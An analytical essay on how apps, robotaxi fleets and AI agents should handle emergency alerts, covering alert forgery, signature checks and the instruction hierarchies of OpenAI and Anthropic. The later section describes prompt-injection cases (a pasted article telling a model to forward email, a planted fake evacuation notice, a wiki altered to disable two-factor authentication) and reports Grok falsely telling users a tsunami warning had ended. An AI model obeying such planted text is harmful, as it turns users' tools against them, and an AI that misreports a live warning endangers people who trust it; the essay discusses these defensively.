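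Apps sometimes show open roads as closed without any official order. In September 2026 Google Maps did this with the A9, the main road north from Perth in Scotland. It sent drivers through villages such as Guay, Tulliemet and Ballinluig on a single-lane road, which soon filled with traffic in both directions. Some drivers had to reverse to get out, according to *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026), which drew on a BBC report. Loupia reported that residents of three villages couldn't leave home. Google said it had fixed the problem, but users still reported traffic trouble days later.

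Google Maps has wrongly shown German motorways as closed at least twice. On 29 May 2025, at the start of a public holiday, it marked motorways near Berlin, Düsseldorf, Dortmund and other cities as closed. Drivers seeking other routes caused jams, and some contacted the police, according to Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country*. The cause was unknown at the time, and GovTech's *Why did Google Maps falsely say most of the German autobahns were* suggested checking a second map. On 10 March 2026, the app showed part of the A3 near Wiesbaden as closed for more than half a day. The head of the city's transport department said corrections should take "minutes, not hours", according to the City of Wiesbaden's *False Report Circulated for Hours*.

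These cases show the harm a mistaken official closure could cause if every app obeyed it. The Scottish detour caused problems even on a normal September weekend, and the same mistake during an evacuation could trap people.

A false closure can also be hard to detect because an app that diverts its users leaves fewer of them on the road to show that it is open. This matters less on a motorway, where plenty of people drive without directions. Google could look for phones moving at full speed along a road that its map marks as closed, and ask someone to check. It shouldn't reopen the road automatically, because fire engines and fleeing residents also drive along closed roads in an evacuation, and their phone data alone would look just like that of traffic on the A9.

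Los Angeles County and Hawaii both cancelled their false alerts faster than Google corrected the mistaken closure of the A3. This is partly because people complain immediately about a false alert sent to millions of phones, while a mistaken closure looks like an ordinary diversion to each driver.

### What the error rates are

Nobody publishes an error rate for evacuation orders or emergency road closures in the United States. The best figures are for other kinds of warning. Very few of ShakeAlert's alerts have been for earthquakes that never happened, but about 70 percent of the National Weather Service's tornado warnings have historically been false alarms. Forecasters accept that rate because a missed tornado can kill people, while taking shelter unnecessarily does little harm.

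Officials issued 209 evacuation notifications for the Eaton and Palisades fires in Los Angeles County in January 2025, of which 90 were warnings and 119 were orders, according to McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025). The county says it sent dozens of phone alerts that month without incident, and admits that one, for the Kenneth fire, went to the wrong area. This suggests that at most a few percent of phone alerts went to areas officials hadn't intended. It is little evidence of whether officials chose the right areas, or chose them in time.

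Counting messages also understates the Kenneth mistake. Suppose the county sent 60 correct alerts to 50,000 people each, for a total of 3 million deliveries. The one wrong alert added nearly 10 million. More than 98 percent of the messages would then be right, even though about three-quarters of the deliveries were wrong. Mistakes about area tend to make alerts too large, so an alert that reaches a particular car can be far less likely to be right for that car than a message picked at random is to be right. A fleet operator could allow for this by being more suspicious of alerts that cover larger areas.

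Wrong evacuation orders are also hard to identify. Everyone in a large zone may have been right to leave even if most homes survived, because nobody could have known which ones would burn. A better test is whether the order was reasonable given what officials knew, and whether people had time to act on it. By that test, the 3:25 a.m. alert in Altadena looks reasonable but late for many streets, and the road closures in Lahaina may have been reasonable given the downed wires but dangerous for the people they blocked.

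Researchers could now properly measure how late evacuation orders came in at least one disaster. Fire Safety Research Institute's *Southern California Fires Timeline Report Released* (2025) links to a spreadsheet of timestamped observations of the Eaton and Palisades fires, including high-confidence sightings of the fire's location. Researchers could compare the time of each zone's order with the time of the first confirmed fire inside it, then calculate how many orders came too late and by how long. Doing the same for ten or twenty fires would give AI designers a far better basis for their rules than a handful of famous failures.

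### Satellites, radio listeners and crowd reports

If official orders often come late, an app might do better to use other sources. The Eaton fire offers a rough test of this, because we know when several other signs of fire appeared west of Lake Avenue.

| Sign of fire west of Lake Avenue | Time | Compared with the 3:25 a.m. alert | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls reporting fire | From 10:50 p.m. | Up to 4 hours 35 minutes earlier | None of the locations matched a building on the state's damage list |
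| First confirmed building fire | 12:55 a.m. | 2 hours 30 minutes earlier | Confirmed, but only afterwards |
| Fire crew's radio report | 2:18 a.m. | 1 hour 7 minutes earlier | Correct, and it prompted the official decision |
| Satellite images of the front crossing | After 5 a.m. | More than 1 hour 30 minutes later | Tracks the main front better than scattered fires |

An app that acted on the emergency calls would have warned people before any confirmed damage in the area, but on faulty evidence. Citygate thought that reports of fire there before 1 a.m. probably came from downed power lines. On another night, acting on similar calls could have sent thousands of people onto the roads unnecessarily, where they would have been in the way of fire engines.

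The radio report looks more useful. A listener who posted the 2:18 call two minutes later would have given west Altadena 65 more minutes of warning than the official alert did. Watch Duty, a non-profit app launched in California in 2021, has staff and volunteers, including retired firefighters and dispatchers, who listen to emergency radio, check cameras and post updates alongside official evacuation zones. More than a million people installed it during the January 2025 fires, but that doesn't show its posts are accurate, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of them with official orders across many fires.

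Watch Duty also depends on the same firefighters as the county. It can publish without waiting for officials to make and relay an evacuation decision, which took over an hour in Altadena, but it can't report what no crew has seen. Its alerts then lack the commander's judgement about whether everyone should leave at once or the nearest streets should go first.

Satellites could help when smoke and wind keep aircraft and crews from seeing the fire. Since the Eaton fire, the county fire department has adopted FireGuard, a National Guard satellite programme. It is also testing images from the company OroraTech to track fires and the embers they throw ahead. The main gap in Altadena was in tracking embers. An app that waited for satellites to show the fire front crossing Lake Avenue would have acted even later than the officials did. The department hasn't published the test results, so it isn't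 clear whether satellites can detect ember fires soon enough to save much time.

Crowd reports are fast, but they can outlast the hazard. Google Maps normally asks other drivers to confirm a reported crash or obstacle and deletes the report if nobody does. In October 2026 this failed in some places, including Chicago, and reports stayed on the map for hours or even days (McNeal, 2026, *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away*). An outdated crash report delays a driver by a few minutes, but if the report were of fire on the only road out, it could send a whole neighbourhood the wrong way.

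Unofficial sources therefore work better for keeping people out of an area than for moving them. If a radio listener reports fire north of Lake Avenue, an app can stop routing through-traffic there and show residents the report with its time and source, since an unnecessary detour does drivers little harm. Closing an exit or sending a car away from someone who has asked for a ride requires stronger evidence, whether the report comes from a volunteer or the sheriff.

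## Whether a machine can tell a genuine alert from a forged one

A robotaxi company has to know that the order came from the sheriff of Alder County before it can ask whether the sheriff is right about a fire. A computer can verify the sender almost with certainty on some channels but hardly at all on others.

### What proves who sent an alert

The best proof that an alert is genuine is a digital signature. When the county's duty officer sends an alert, the software computes a short fingerprint of the message, called a hash, and encrypts it with a private key that only the county holds. Anyone with the matching public key can decrypt the fingerprint and compare it with one computed from the message they received. If somebody has changed the message in transit, even by moving one corner of the polygon that marks the alert area, the fingerprints differ and the message fails the check.

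A digital signature shows only that someone with a particular key signed the message, so the recipient also needs a register of which office holds which key. IPAWS, FEMA's public alert system, keeps such a register, and FEMA lets an agency alert the public only after a state official or tribal leader has signed its application. The register also lists each agency's territory, so even a genuine sheriff's office can't send an evacuation order to the next county.

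Once an alert passes the gateway's checks, IPAWS adds its own signature, according to the FCC's *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems* (2026). A broadcaster's equipment therefore needs only one public key, rather than a separate key for each of the more than 2,000 authorities that use IPAWS. A robotaxi company could rely on the same key, though it would be trusting FEMA to have properly checked the county that sent the alert.

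Software also has to check the message's time and identifier. If someone records a genuine evacuation alert and sends it again a year later, the signature still matches.

Most other channels lack some or all of these protections:

| Channel | Signature | Register of senders | Check on the sender's area |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAP message through IPAWS | Required | Yes | Yes |
| CAP message to a broadcaster from another system | Optional | Depends on the system | Depends on the system |
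| Phone broadcast, from tower to phone | None | None that the phone can consult | None that the phone can make |
| Older broadcast relay | None | Stations listen to assigned sources | A location code, with no proof of authority there |
| Email | Sometimes, for the sender's domain | Only if the recipient keeps one | None |
| Telephone call | None | Only if the recipient keeps one | None |
| Social media post | None | At most, the platform confirms who owns the account | None |

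Stations must reject a CAP message with an invalid signature, but they may still broadcast one with no signature (second row). The FCC has proposed to close this odd gap. California's geofencing messages can arrive by telephone, so a company that wants proof of the sender has to arrange it in advance. Anyone can also plant text in emails and posts to mislead an AI agent that reads them.

### False alerts from real accounts

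A valid signature proves who sent a message, but not that the message is true. Los Angeles County itself sent the Kenneth fire warning to nearly 10 million people by mistake. Attackers also don't need to forge a signature if they get into an official's account.

On 20 June 2026, phones in São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro and elsewhere in Brazil received a fake "extreme" alert containing a misspelt Portuguese word for misanthropy, after someone compromised the platform that the national civil defence agency uses to send alerts, according to SC Media's *Brazil’s emergency alert system investigated after ‘extreme’ fake alert sent* (2026). IstoÉ's *Alertas Falsos Defesa Civil* (2026) reported the agency's estimate that 30 million people in seven states and the Federal District received false alerts. Some of the messages warned of an alien attack.

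Signatures probably wouldn't have stopped the attackers, because they sent their messages through the official platform, but an area check might have. Sputnik Brasil, a Russian state outlet, reported in *Contas da Defesa Civil do Pará são usadas em disparos de alertas* (2026) that the attackers used accounts belonging to the civil defence of one state, Pará, to reach six state capitals. If that is right, restricting Pará's accounts to Pará would have stopped most of the messages, unless the attackers also controlled the software that enforced the restriction.

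Hackers in Brazil sent out fake alerts of an "alien invasion", which people soon joked about, according to InternetUA's *У Бразилії через хакерську атаку розіслали фейкові попередження про «вторгнення прибульців»* (2026), which relayed a report by the Brazilian outlet G1. A program that checked only the severity level would have registered an extreme alert from the national authority. A language model would have classified the text as nonsense, but that check could fail if the next attacker copied the wording of a real evacuation order.

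### Forgeries so far

American broadcasters have the longest record of false alerts. A hoax in 2013 warned of a zombie attack, and cable subscribers in one county received false alerts about a "radiological hazard". In autumn 2025, attackers took over poorly secured equipment at several radio stations and aired alert tones and a song containing racial slurs. MeriTalk's *FCC urges action after obscene material airs in hack* describes the FCC's late-November notice urging stations to secure their equipment. Successful attacks continued into 2026, which led the agency to make basic security compulsory in June.

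The FCC (2026) published that order on 31 July and gave stations 60 days to comply. Many had a lot of work to do, since about 23 percent of the alerting devices in a 2023 nationwide test were running outdated software or were models that no longer received regular updates. One careless station can also affect others, because stations in the older relay system pick up alerts from one another.

Forged phone alerts have so far appeared only in laboratory tests, at least in the United States. In *From Spoofing to Trust*, Abou Hasna, Chendeb and El Falou (2026) sent forged alerts to four phones and a tablet in a controlled setting, and all five displayed them. The broadcast from tower to phone includes no proof of who sent it, partly because the designers wanted alerts to reach phones without a subscription. Researchers have known about this weakness for years, and *You have been warned* (2022)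 examined it in 5G networks.

The FCC knows of no successful attack of this kind on American phone alerts, and it declined to require carriers to guard against one. No commenter had asked for such a rule. That decision was reasonable for phones that only display a message, but it would be less so if cars acted on the same broadcast, because attackers would then have more to gain. A fleet can avoid the problem by reading signed CAP messages from a server instead, although it would then depend on its internet connection.

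Warning apps have had more serious security failures. Late on Sunday, 1 November 2026, people in Kyiv received false warnings of radiation, a chemical threat and street fighting through Air Alert, an officially supported app with 6.6 million users. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps to spread fake nuclear attack*, reported that the messages looked genuine and used the app's familiar recorded voice. Hours later, a Kyiv-based hacking group said it had sent false warnings of a nuclear launch through the app of Russia's emergencies ministry. Antoniuk describes this as retaliation, but Lister, Vlasova and Chernova (2026), in *Fake warnings of nuclear attack posted on hacked Russian and Ukrainian emergency*, found it unclear whether the two attacks were linked.

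Both governments said their other warning channels still worked, and Ukraine's Air Force quickly told people to ignore the messages. Software that compared the app with a second official channel could therefore have detected the forgery. But Air Alert's developers still had to suspend the service while Ukrainian authorities expected another large Russian strike. The notifications worked again by early Monday, but the map of incoming threats did not.

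A forger can sometimes deceive a machine without imitating an official. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert used 99 phones to make Google Maps show a nearly empty street in Berlin as jammed. A signature could not have exposed this, because the phones and their locations were real. Since traffic data can be manipulated this way, it is weak evidence of whether an evacuation order is genuine.

### The CodeRED attack

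The most damaging American attack of this period, on CodeRED, doesn't seem to have involved forged alerts. Cities and counties used CodeRED, a commercial platform sold by OnSolve and its parent brand Crisis24, to phone and message residents about floods, gas leaks, fires and missing people. Many also used it to write the alerts they sent through IPAWS.

On 10 November 2025 the agencies lost access. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Attack Disrupts Local Emergency Alert System Across US* reported that a criminal group called INC Ransom claimed responsibility. The group said it had got into OnSolve's systems on 1 November and encrypted files on the 10th, and suggested that talks had failed because the company would pay only $100,000. The group also stole names, addresses, phone numbers and passwords, some of which later appeared online.

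IPAWS then disconnected the agencies that used CodeRED, according to the City of Fort Worth's *Public Safety Notice* (2025). This was a sensible precaution, because attackers with an agency's credentials could have sent an alert that passed every check. But it also meant a county could lose both its own messaging system and its direct route to phones and broadcasters within days.

How much this mattered depended on what other ways an agency had to reach residents. Fort Worth said its backup could still send phone alerts. Beltrami County, Minnesota, which had used CodeRED for 12 years, had fewer options. *CodeRED Decommissioned* (Muller, 2025) explained that the county had no way to call residents, and that it could ask the state to send a phone alert on its behalf, but this would take longer. The county fell back on Facebook, its website, and local radio and television, and told residents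 to hang up on anyone who contacted them through CodeRED in its name.

Local governments in 15 states issued notices about the attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack Disrupts OnSolve CodeRED Emergency Notification System*. Crisis24 permanently shut down the old platform and moved customers to a new one, using data from a backup dated 31 March 2025. Some residents who had signed up after that date were missing from the new platform and may have assumed they would still get a call. The national Emergency Alert System kept working throughout.

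A routing app that monitored the IPAWS feed that month would have received fewer local alerts but seen no sign of a fault, because Weather Service warnings would have kept arriving. If the app took a lack of alerts to mean safety, it would have rated the counties that couldn't send alerts as the safest. Delay can also do harm when nobody has forged anything. Suppose that sending an evacuation order through the state adds 20 minutes, and residents have 25 minutes to get out. If the order's benefit shrinks evenly over that time, the delay removes four-fifths of it.

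Software needs to distinguish a county that has issued no alerts from one it has lost contact with. A county could send a signed message every ten minutes to confirm that its connection works and list the orders in force. If two of these messages failed to arrive, a fleet operator would mark the county's status as unknown. It would keep the last known closures in place, give more weight to weather warnings and fire crews' radio reports, and stop telling passengers that an area was clear.

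IPAWS has a test that partly serves this purpose, but it is far too infrequent. Each authority must show once a month that it can compose and send a message. According to FEMA's *Alerting Authorities*, an authority that misses three months in a row loses live access until it passes. A county can therefore also lose the ability to send live alerts by neglecting its tests, and a company that checks only whether the county is on the register might not find out.

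### How people and fleets react to a forgery

People who receive a strange alert usually look out of the window, check the news or ask a neighbour. They do this at different speeds and reach different conclusions, which limits the damage from a forged alert. A fleet of machines running one program lacks this protection because every machine reaches the same conclusion.

Suppose a forged evacuation order reaches 1,000 drivers, and each has a 10 percent chance of obeying it without checking. About 100 cars set off. Now suppose it reaches 1,000 robotaxis whose shared software has a 10 percent chance of accepting it. The average is again 100 cars, but either all of them move or none do. If the harm from congestion grows with the square of the number of cars, the drivers cause about 100², or 10,000, units of harm. The fleet causes an average of 0.1 × 1,000², or 100,000, which is ten times as much.

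This comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage. Looking outside didn't help people in Hawaii during the false missile alert of 2018, because nobody can see a ballistic missile from a window. A company can also turn its whole fleet around with one instruction, but only after it discovers the forgery, and an empty car has no passengers who could ask others nearby whether the alert is real.

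If companies verify orders in different ways, a single forgery is less likely to move all of their fleets. Fire crews want every company's cars to behave the same way, but the companies could check an order differently and still respond identically if it is genuine.

Automatic obedience also gives people a new reason to forge alerts. A false alert on a phone causes alarm, but one that fleets of cars obey can clear a street or fill the only road out of a town. The probability *p* that an order is right therefore depends partly on how machines respond to orders. If a channel carries 100 orders a year, all correct, and attackers add five forgeries once cars start to obey it, *p* falls from 100 percent to about 95 percent.

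That would still justify acting at once if obeying a wrong order did as much harm as obeying a right one did good, and checking first lost a fifth of the benefit. In that case, the company should act without checking when an order is more than 83 percent likely to be genuine. But a forger can choose the time and place that would do the most harm. If forged orders do ten times as much harm, the threshold rises to 98 percent and the company should check first.

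### What each defence costs in delay

| Defence | What it stops | What can still get through | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and register | Forgeries by outsiders, altered messages | Stolen accounts, honest mistakes | Under a second for CAP |
| Limits on area and duration | Large disruptions from one message | Small forgeries | None for small orders |
| Second source | A forgery on one channel | A forgery on a platform that feeds both | About ten seconds if automatic |
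| Confirmation by phone | Most forgeries, including those from stolen accounts | Mistakes that the official also believes | Several minutes, or more if the line is busy |

Signatures are the easiest defence wherever messages travel as data, but they would slow the older relay system, which sends its codes as sound. The FCC cites an estimate that a signature would add 8.6 seconds, probably at every relay. If so, an alert that passed through four stations would arrive about 34 seconds late. That delay is only about 2 percent of a 25-minute escape, but it would ruin an earthquake warning.

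Authentication may also cause equipment to reject genuine alerts. FEMA's *EAS Digital Certification Update Required* (2024) warned stations that any device without a new certificate would be unable to authenticate IPAWS messages after 28 April. Certificates often last only a year, and a station that loses its internet connection in a disaster can't fetch a new one. Such rejections seem to be rare. Only 23 of the 20,682 participants in the 2023 test reported a problem with the signature, but that was a planned test, and most networks were presumably working.

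Limits on area and duration also don't delay small orders. A company could obey any signed order covering up to ten blocks for up to an hour, and have a person review anything larger or longer. It should count the total area under all current orders, since a forger could otherwise cover a large area with twenty small ones. But some of the most urgent genuine orders, such as those for a fast wildfire, are large and would have to wait for review.

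A second source is valuable only if an attacker would have to break into it separately. If each of two unrelated channels has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that both carry a forgery is at most about 1 in 10,000. If one platform feeds both, it is still 1 in 100. Abou Hasna and colleagues propose that phones compare an alert with what neighbouring towers are broadcasting and flag it if it comes from only one tower. This seems useful in a city, but on a mountain road with one tower in range, the phone might flag a genuine fire alert.

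Confirmation by phone is the only defence in the table that brings in someone who may know whether there is a fire. The company has to call the number in its own register, because the number in a forged message may reach the forger. The check also fails if nobody answers. Dispatchers waited on hold for Waymo during the San Francisco blackout, and in a large fire Waymo could easily have to wait for dispatchers.

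California's two-minute limit leaves time for one short call. A company could avoid even that call by giving each dispatcher a device that shows a new code every minute, as many banks do. Reading out six digits takes a few seconds, and a stranger on the phone wouldn't have them. The company could stop accepting trips into the area right away, since that is easy to reverse, and wait for the code before moving a car with a passenger inside.

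Large, fast fires remain the hardest case because a genuine order, like a forged one, would cover a wide area, demand immediate action and leave no time to call back to confirm it. Counties could make such orders harder to fake by requiring two officers to sign them from separate accounts, so that an attacker would have to steal two accounts instead of one. In Alder County, this might delay the sheriff's order by a minute.

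## Whose instructions a chatbot or AI agent should follow in an emergency

A robotaxi company can have its servers check a signed order before any car moves. A chatbot or AI agent, however, runs on a language model, which usually receives an alert mixed in with other text. An agent arranging a delivery might read the customer's request, a courier firm's prices, three emails and a county web page announcing an evacuation as one long sequence of words. The words alone don't show which of these the agent should obey, so the companies that train the models have ranked the possible sources of instructions.

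### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank instructions

OpenAI (2025) ranks the instructions its models receive in the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, its public document on how the models should behave. OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, followed by its rules for particular products, then instructions from developers (the businesses that build products on its models), then instructions from users, and finally defaults that context alone can override. Everything else the model reads, such as web pages, attachments, images and search results, has no authority unless someone higher in the ranking grants it some.

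A model following the Spec first collects possible instructions from the Spec itself and from the unquoted text of messages from OpenAI, the developer and the user. It then drops any that conflict with a higher-ranked instruction, are superseded by a later message at the same level, or look like a mistake. A sheriff's order on a web page isn't a possible instruction because it comes from none of these sources. The model can learn from the page that there is a fire, but the page itself gives it no duty to obey the order.

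OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new edition on 29 October 2026 that keeps the ranking. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the two editions and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". But users can now explicitly override a previously fixed rule about limiting side effects, such as spending money or sending emails.

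Anthropic's ranking is looser. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names three "principals" whose instructions Anthropic's model Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, then operators (OpenAI's "developers"), then users. Claude may refuse even Anthropic if asked to do something wrong, and users are entitled to some things that operators can't take away. Claude should treat any instructions in sources that aren't principals, such as emails, documents and search results, "as information rather than as commands".

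An operator's instructions can cause trouble in an emergency. Askell and colleagues give the example of an airline that tells its customer service chatbot not to discuss the weather. They think Claude should comply, because the airline probably doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays. That is sensible on an ordinary day, but if a passenger asks whether to drive to the airport through a hurricane, the operator surely shouldn't be able to forbid a warning about the danger.

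Neither ranking includes the sheriff, but a sheriff's order can still affect an agent through the law. The 2025 Model Spec tells models to obey applicable law, and neither developers nor users can override that. Since an evacuation order in California closes the area to the public, an agent that learns of a genuine order has a reason not to send anyone there.

This doesn't require a model to obey every emergency decree. OpenAI makes the legal rule subject to its "red lines", which forbid using its models to erode participation in civic processes. A ban on parliament's activities like President Yoon's would plainly erode that participation. If local law does force a model to leave something out, the 2025 text requires the model to tell the user what kind of information is missing and why, whereas readers aren't told when a feed demotes a post.

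### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model will read, in the hope that the model follows them. The attacker doesn't have to break into the agent or steal a password. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article about productivity whose last line is an instruction to search the user's email and forward the results to a stranger. OpenAI warns that it can be "extremely difficult" for a model to tell such text from real instructions when no formatting separates them. The company is still working on the problem. Its paper *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes an automated attacker it trained to find weaknesses in its own models.

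A fake evacuation notice would make an effective prompt injection, because people expect such notices to be urgent and demand action. The 2025 Model Spec says models should not reinterpret their rules even if a lower-ranked message claims that thousands of people will die otherwise. A genuine tsunami warning makes much the same claim and may be correct, so wording is a poor way to tell real warnings from fake ones.

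Suppose a company's agents arrange 100,000 deliveries in a day. Ten are going to addresses under a real evacuation order that the agents read about online, and attackers have planted fake notices that affect another 40. Agents that obey every notice will cancel 50 deliveries, 40 of them wrongly. If they instead treat each notice as a reason to check an official source, they will make 50 lookups and cancel only the ten. Attackers would also have less reason to plant notices.

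A user can give a web page some authority by telling the agent to follow the county's evacuation instructions, but the agent still shouldn't follow every instruction on it. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to apply the security steps on a company wiki, which an attacker has altered to include turning off two-factor authentication. The assistant should question that step before doing anything. Similarly, an agent could use the county's page to choose a route and shelter, but should stop if the page has a request for the user's bank details.

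Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude should be wary of a message in the user's turn that claims without proof to come from the operator, but less wary if the message asks for more caution. Their example is a request not to swear, which Claude would accept from the user anyway. An agent could likewise postpone a booking in response to an unverified alert, but not share the user's location or spend money.

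The comparison is weaker when caution does harm. Not swearing does almost no harm, but postponing a delivery of insulin could be dangerous. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, models should similarly default to inaction when two of its fixed rules conflict. This makes sense for most office work, but not for an agent that has cancelled one ride away from a fire and hasn't yet booked another.

### Chatbots and the July 2025 tsunami

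A chatbot that correctly treats alerts as information can still get the information wrong. On 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, and people around the Pacific asked chatbots whether they were in danger. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center, the US agency that issues Hawaii's tsunami warnings, had one in force for the whole state that afternoon and evening. The official times below come mainly from a Honolulu Civil Beat article by Businger, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaii.

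| Hawaii time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:25 p.m. | The earthquake strikes |
| 2:43 p.m. | The centre issues a tsunami warning and expects waves of 3 to 10 feet in exposed harbours |
| 3:23 p.m. | The time at which, according to Grok, the centre cancelled the warning |
| 7:10 to 7:17 p.m. | The first waves are due at Kauai and Maui |
| About 10:38 p.m. | The centre downgrades the warning to an advisory |
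| By 11:05 p.m. | Maui County lifts its evacuation orders |
| 30 July | The state announces that the centre has cancelled the advisory |

Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the social network X, repeatedly told users that the tsunami warning was over, according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, a reprint of an SFGate story. It wrote that the centre had cancelled the warning at 3:23 p.m. "after data showed no significant waves", and added, "No impacts occurred – Hawaii is safe." The warning still had more than seven hours left, and the first wave wasn't due for almost four. Anyone who believed Grok and went back to the beach could have been there when the wave arrived.

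Four minutes after making that claim, Grok correctly told someone else that evacuations were under way and that warnings covered Hawaii and parts of Alaska. It probably assembled each answer from whatever posts and pages it found instead of consulting one record of current alerts. A user who saw only the first answer had no sign that it was wrong.

Users reported similar mistakes in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that often appear above its search results. The summaries gave inaccurate information about official warnings in Hawaii and elsewhere. The Star doesn't quote their wording, so it's hard to judge how serious the mistakes were. One critic who called an overview "dangerously wrong" had added "+ai" to the search to make it appear, so other people may not have seen it.

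X didn't respond to SFGate's questions, though Grok replied to one person who complained, "We'll improve accuracy." A Google spokesperson said that Search updates automatically with new information and now showed a dedicated alert for the tsunami. When SFGate's reporter searched on Wednesday morning, the results showed a small "advisory" symbol, which was replaced by ordinary news stories after officials cancelled the advisory for the San Francisco Bay Area. Google had written in May that its overviews had to meet "an even higher bar" for reliable sources on high-stakes questions.

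Nobody in Hawaii died, and the highest wave Businger lists was 5.7 feet, at Kahului on Maui. The screenshots show that both products could fail on a simple factual question during an emergency, but not how often, because people mostly post answers that shock them. To estimate an error rate, researchers would need to ask several chatbots the same question every few minutes during a warning and compare each answer with the centre's log.

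A chatbot should tell people that a warning has ended only if it can find the official cancellation or downgrade, such as the Hawaiʻi Emergency Management Agency's *All Clear* (2025), and it should give the time of that notice. If it can't find one, it should say that the warning may still be in force and link to the centre. This rule would have prevented Grok's mistake. At worst, some people would stay on high ground longer than they needed to.

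Repeating the official message accurately wouldn't have solved everything. Businger argues that the centre's forecasts pointed to harbours facing north and west, while the state kept sounding sirens and evacuating people across whole islands. Schools closed early, hospitals cancelled surgery and traffic came to a standstill, although observers found no discernible tsunami on the south shores. One reader replied that tsunamis can wrap around an island and that ocean buoys can't predict what will happen at a particular beach. A chatbot can't settle that argument during an evacuation, but it could give a south-shore resident both the evacuation instruction and the regional forecast, without suggesting that the forecast cancels the instruction.

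### How to let an agent act on an official alert

The rankings protect users from forged orders, but they work badly when the user can't answer. Someone who asks an agent to manage a week of deliveries and then boards a plane won't see a question about a fire. Most people would want the agent to stop sending couriers into it. OpenAI's 2025 text asks models to assume that users want roughly what a reasonable person would want, but it also forbids an agent to go beyond the tasks the user has agreed to, even when that seems to be in the user's interest. Users therefore have to give permission for emergency actions in advance.

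Askell and colleagues compare the operator to a business owner who takes on a worker from a staffing agency. That worker would leave the building if a fire officer ordered everyone out, without asking the owner or the agency. But the worker can see the officer's uniform and probably the smoke, while an AI agent has only text.

An operator can make up for this by supplying a verified alert feed. FEMA's public IPAWS feed could be the source, as long as the operator's servers check each alert's signature and keep a record of orders that remain in effect after they drop off the feed. The operator would then instruct the agent to treat evacuation orders from this one source as binding when it makes bookings.

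The operator can limit the authority it gives the feed. OpenAI gives the example of a shop that lets a customer's saved preferences change the style of its chatbot's replies but nothing else. The chatbot adds the thank-you the customer asked for but ignores the instruction to grant any shipping discount. The operator could similarly let an alert block a booking but not make a payment or open a link.

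It is safer to have ordinary software read the alert's sender, area and expiry time, and tell the agent only whether the destination is inside the zone. An attacker with a stolen county account then can't use the free-text field to give the agent extra instructions. But counties also use that field to distinguish warnings from orders. The agent could still read the text for information while the software decides whether to block the booking. The software would then sometimes block deliveries when the county had issued only a warning.

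A standing rule can provide some of the same protection. The operator tells the agent to look up official alerts for the start and destination before it sends a person or vehicle anywhere. Because the agent checks the source itself, a planted notice can't make it do anything new. This works even for an agent with only a web browser, although reading an agency's website is less reliable than receiving signed data.

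The agent also has to keep checking for official orders after it books a delivery. Suppose the delivery takes 40 minutes and officials issue an evacuation order at a random moment during it. A single check at the time of booking will miss the order. Checking every ten minutes will catch it before the courier arrives three times out of four, with an average delay of five minutes. A feed that pushes new orders to the agent will catch more of them, and sooner.

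The courier company could also build the block into its booking system, so that no argument to the language model can change the result. But then the system couldn't consider an unusual reason for the trip. Mowshowitz notes that the new Model Spec tells models not to get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. An agent blocked this way presumably shouldn't try another courier firm that doesn't check for evacuations.

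Anthropic generally prefers to train Claude's judgement instead of giving it strict rules. But Askell and colleagues accept that rules make sense when mistakes would do great harm, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. Both conditions apply in an emergency. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a fairly small set of rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults. Checking for alerts belongs with the fixed rules, because it takes almost no effort. The right response to an alert depends much more on who is in danger and why they are travelling.

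### A courier on the way into an evacuation zone

Mowshowitz complains that many examples in the new Model Spec have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A delivery into an evacuation zone is a harder case. At 2:20 p.m. a woman in Alder County's main town asks an agent to send a replacement phone to her father, who lives in the hills. The agent books a courier. At 2:32 the sheriff orders everyone out of the hills, and at 2:34 the agent receives the order through the operator's feed, when the courier is 12 minutes from the edge of the zone.

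| Level of deference | What the agent does at 2:34 | If the daughter insists on the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Tells her about the order and leaves the booking alone | The delivery goes ahead |
| Soft penalty | Recommends sending the phone to a shelter, and has the courier wait outside the zone if she hasn't answered by 2:46 | The delivery goes ahead, once the courier knows about the order and agrees |
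| Hard constraint | Stops the delivery at the edge of the zone and offers to redirect it | The agent refuses and explains why |
| Action without being asked | Cancels the delivery and books her father a ride out | The agent can rebook the courier and cancel the ride, if it isn't too late |

Asking her adds no danger for the first 12 minutes, because the courier is still outside the zone. After that, each minute of waiting takes the courier further in. Asking with a deadline is therefore better than cancelling immediately or waiting indefinitely. Holding the courier at the boundary is also easier to undo than cancelling the delivery. If the emergency order turns out to be forged, the phone arrives late and nobody has left home because of it.

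Whether her insistence should count depends mainly on who would be taking the risk. Mowshowitz takes the new Model Spec to mean that a model should warn people about a bad decision and then let them make it. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect users' decisions "about things within their own life and purview". If she wanted directions to drive to her father herself, both approaches would favour helping her after a clear warning. But she is deciding for the courier, who isn't the agent's user. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to consider the wellbeing of people like the courier, and in its 2025 text OpenAI asks models to limit disruption to them.

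The soft penalty leaves the choice to the courier, but a courier who fears a bad rating or a lost fee may not feel free to refuse. A hard constraint is therefore easier to defend for paid deliveries than for the user's own trips. The constraint doesn't stop the user from driving into the hills with the phone, so the agent should tell her about roadblocks and ask whether her father already has a way out.

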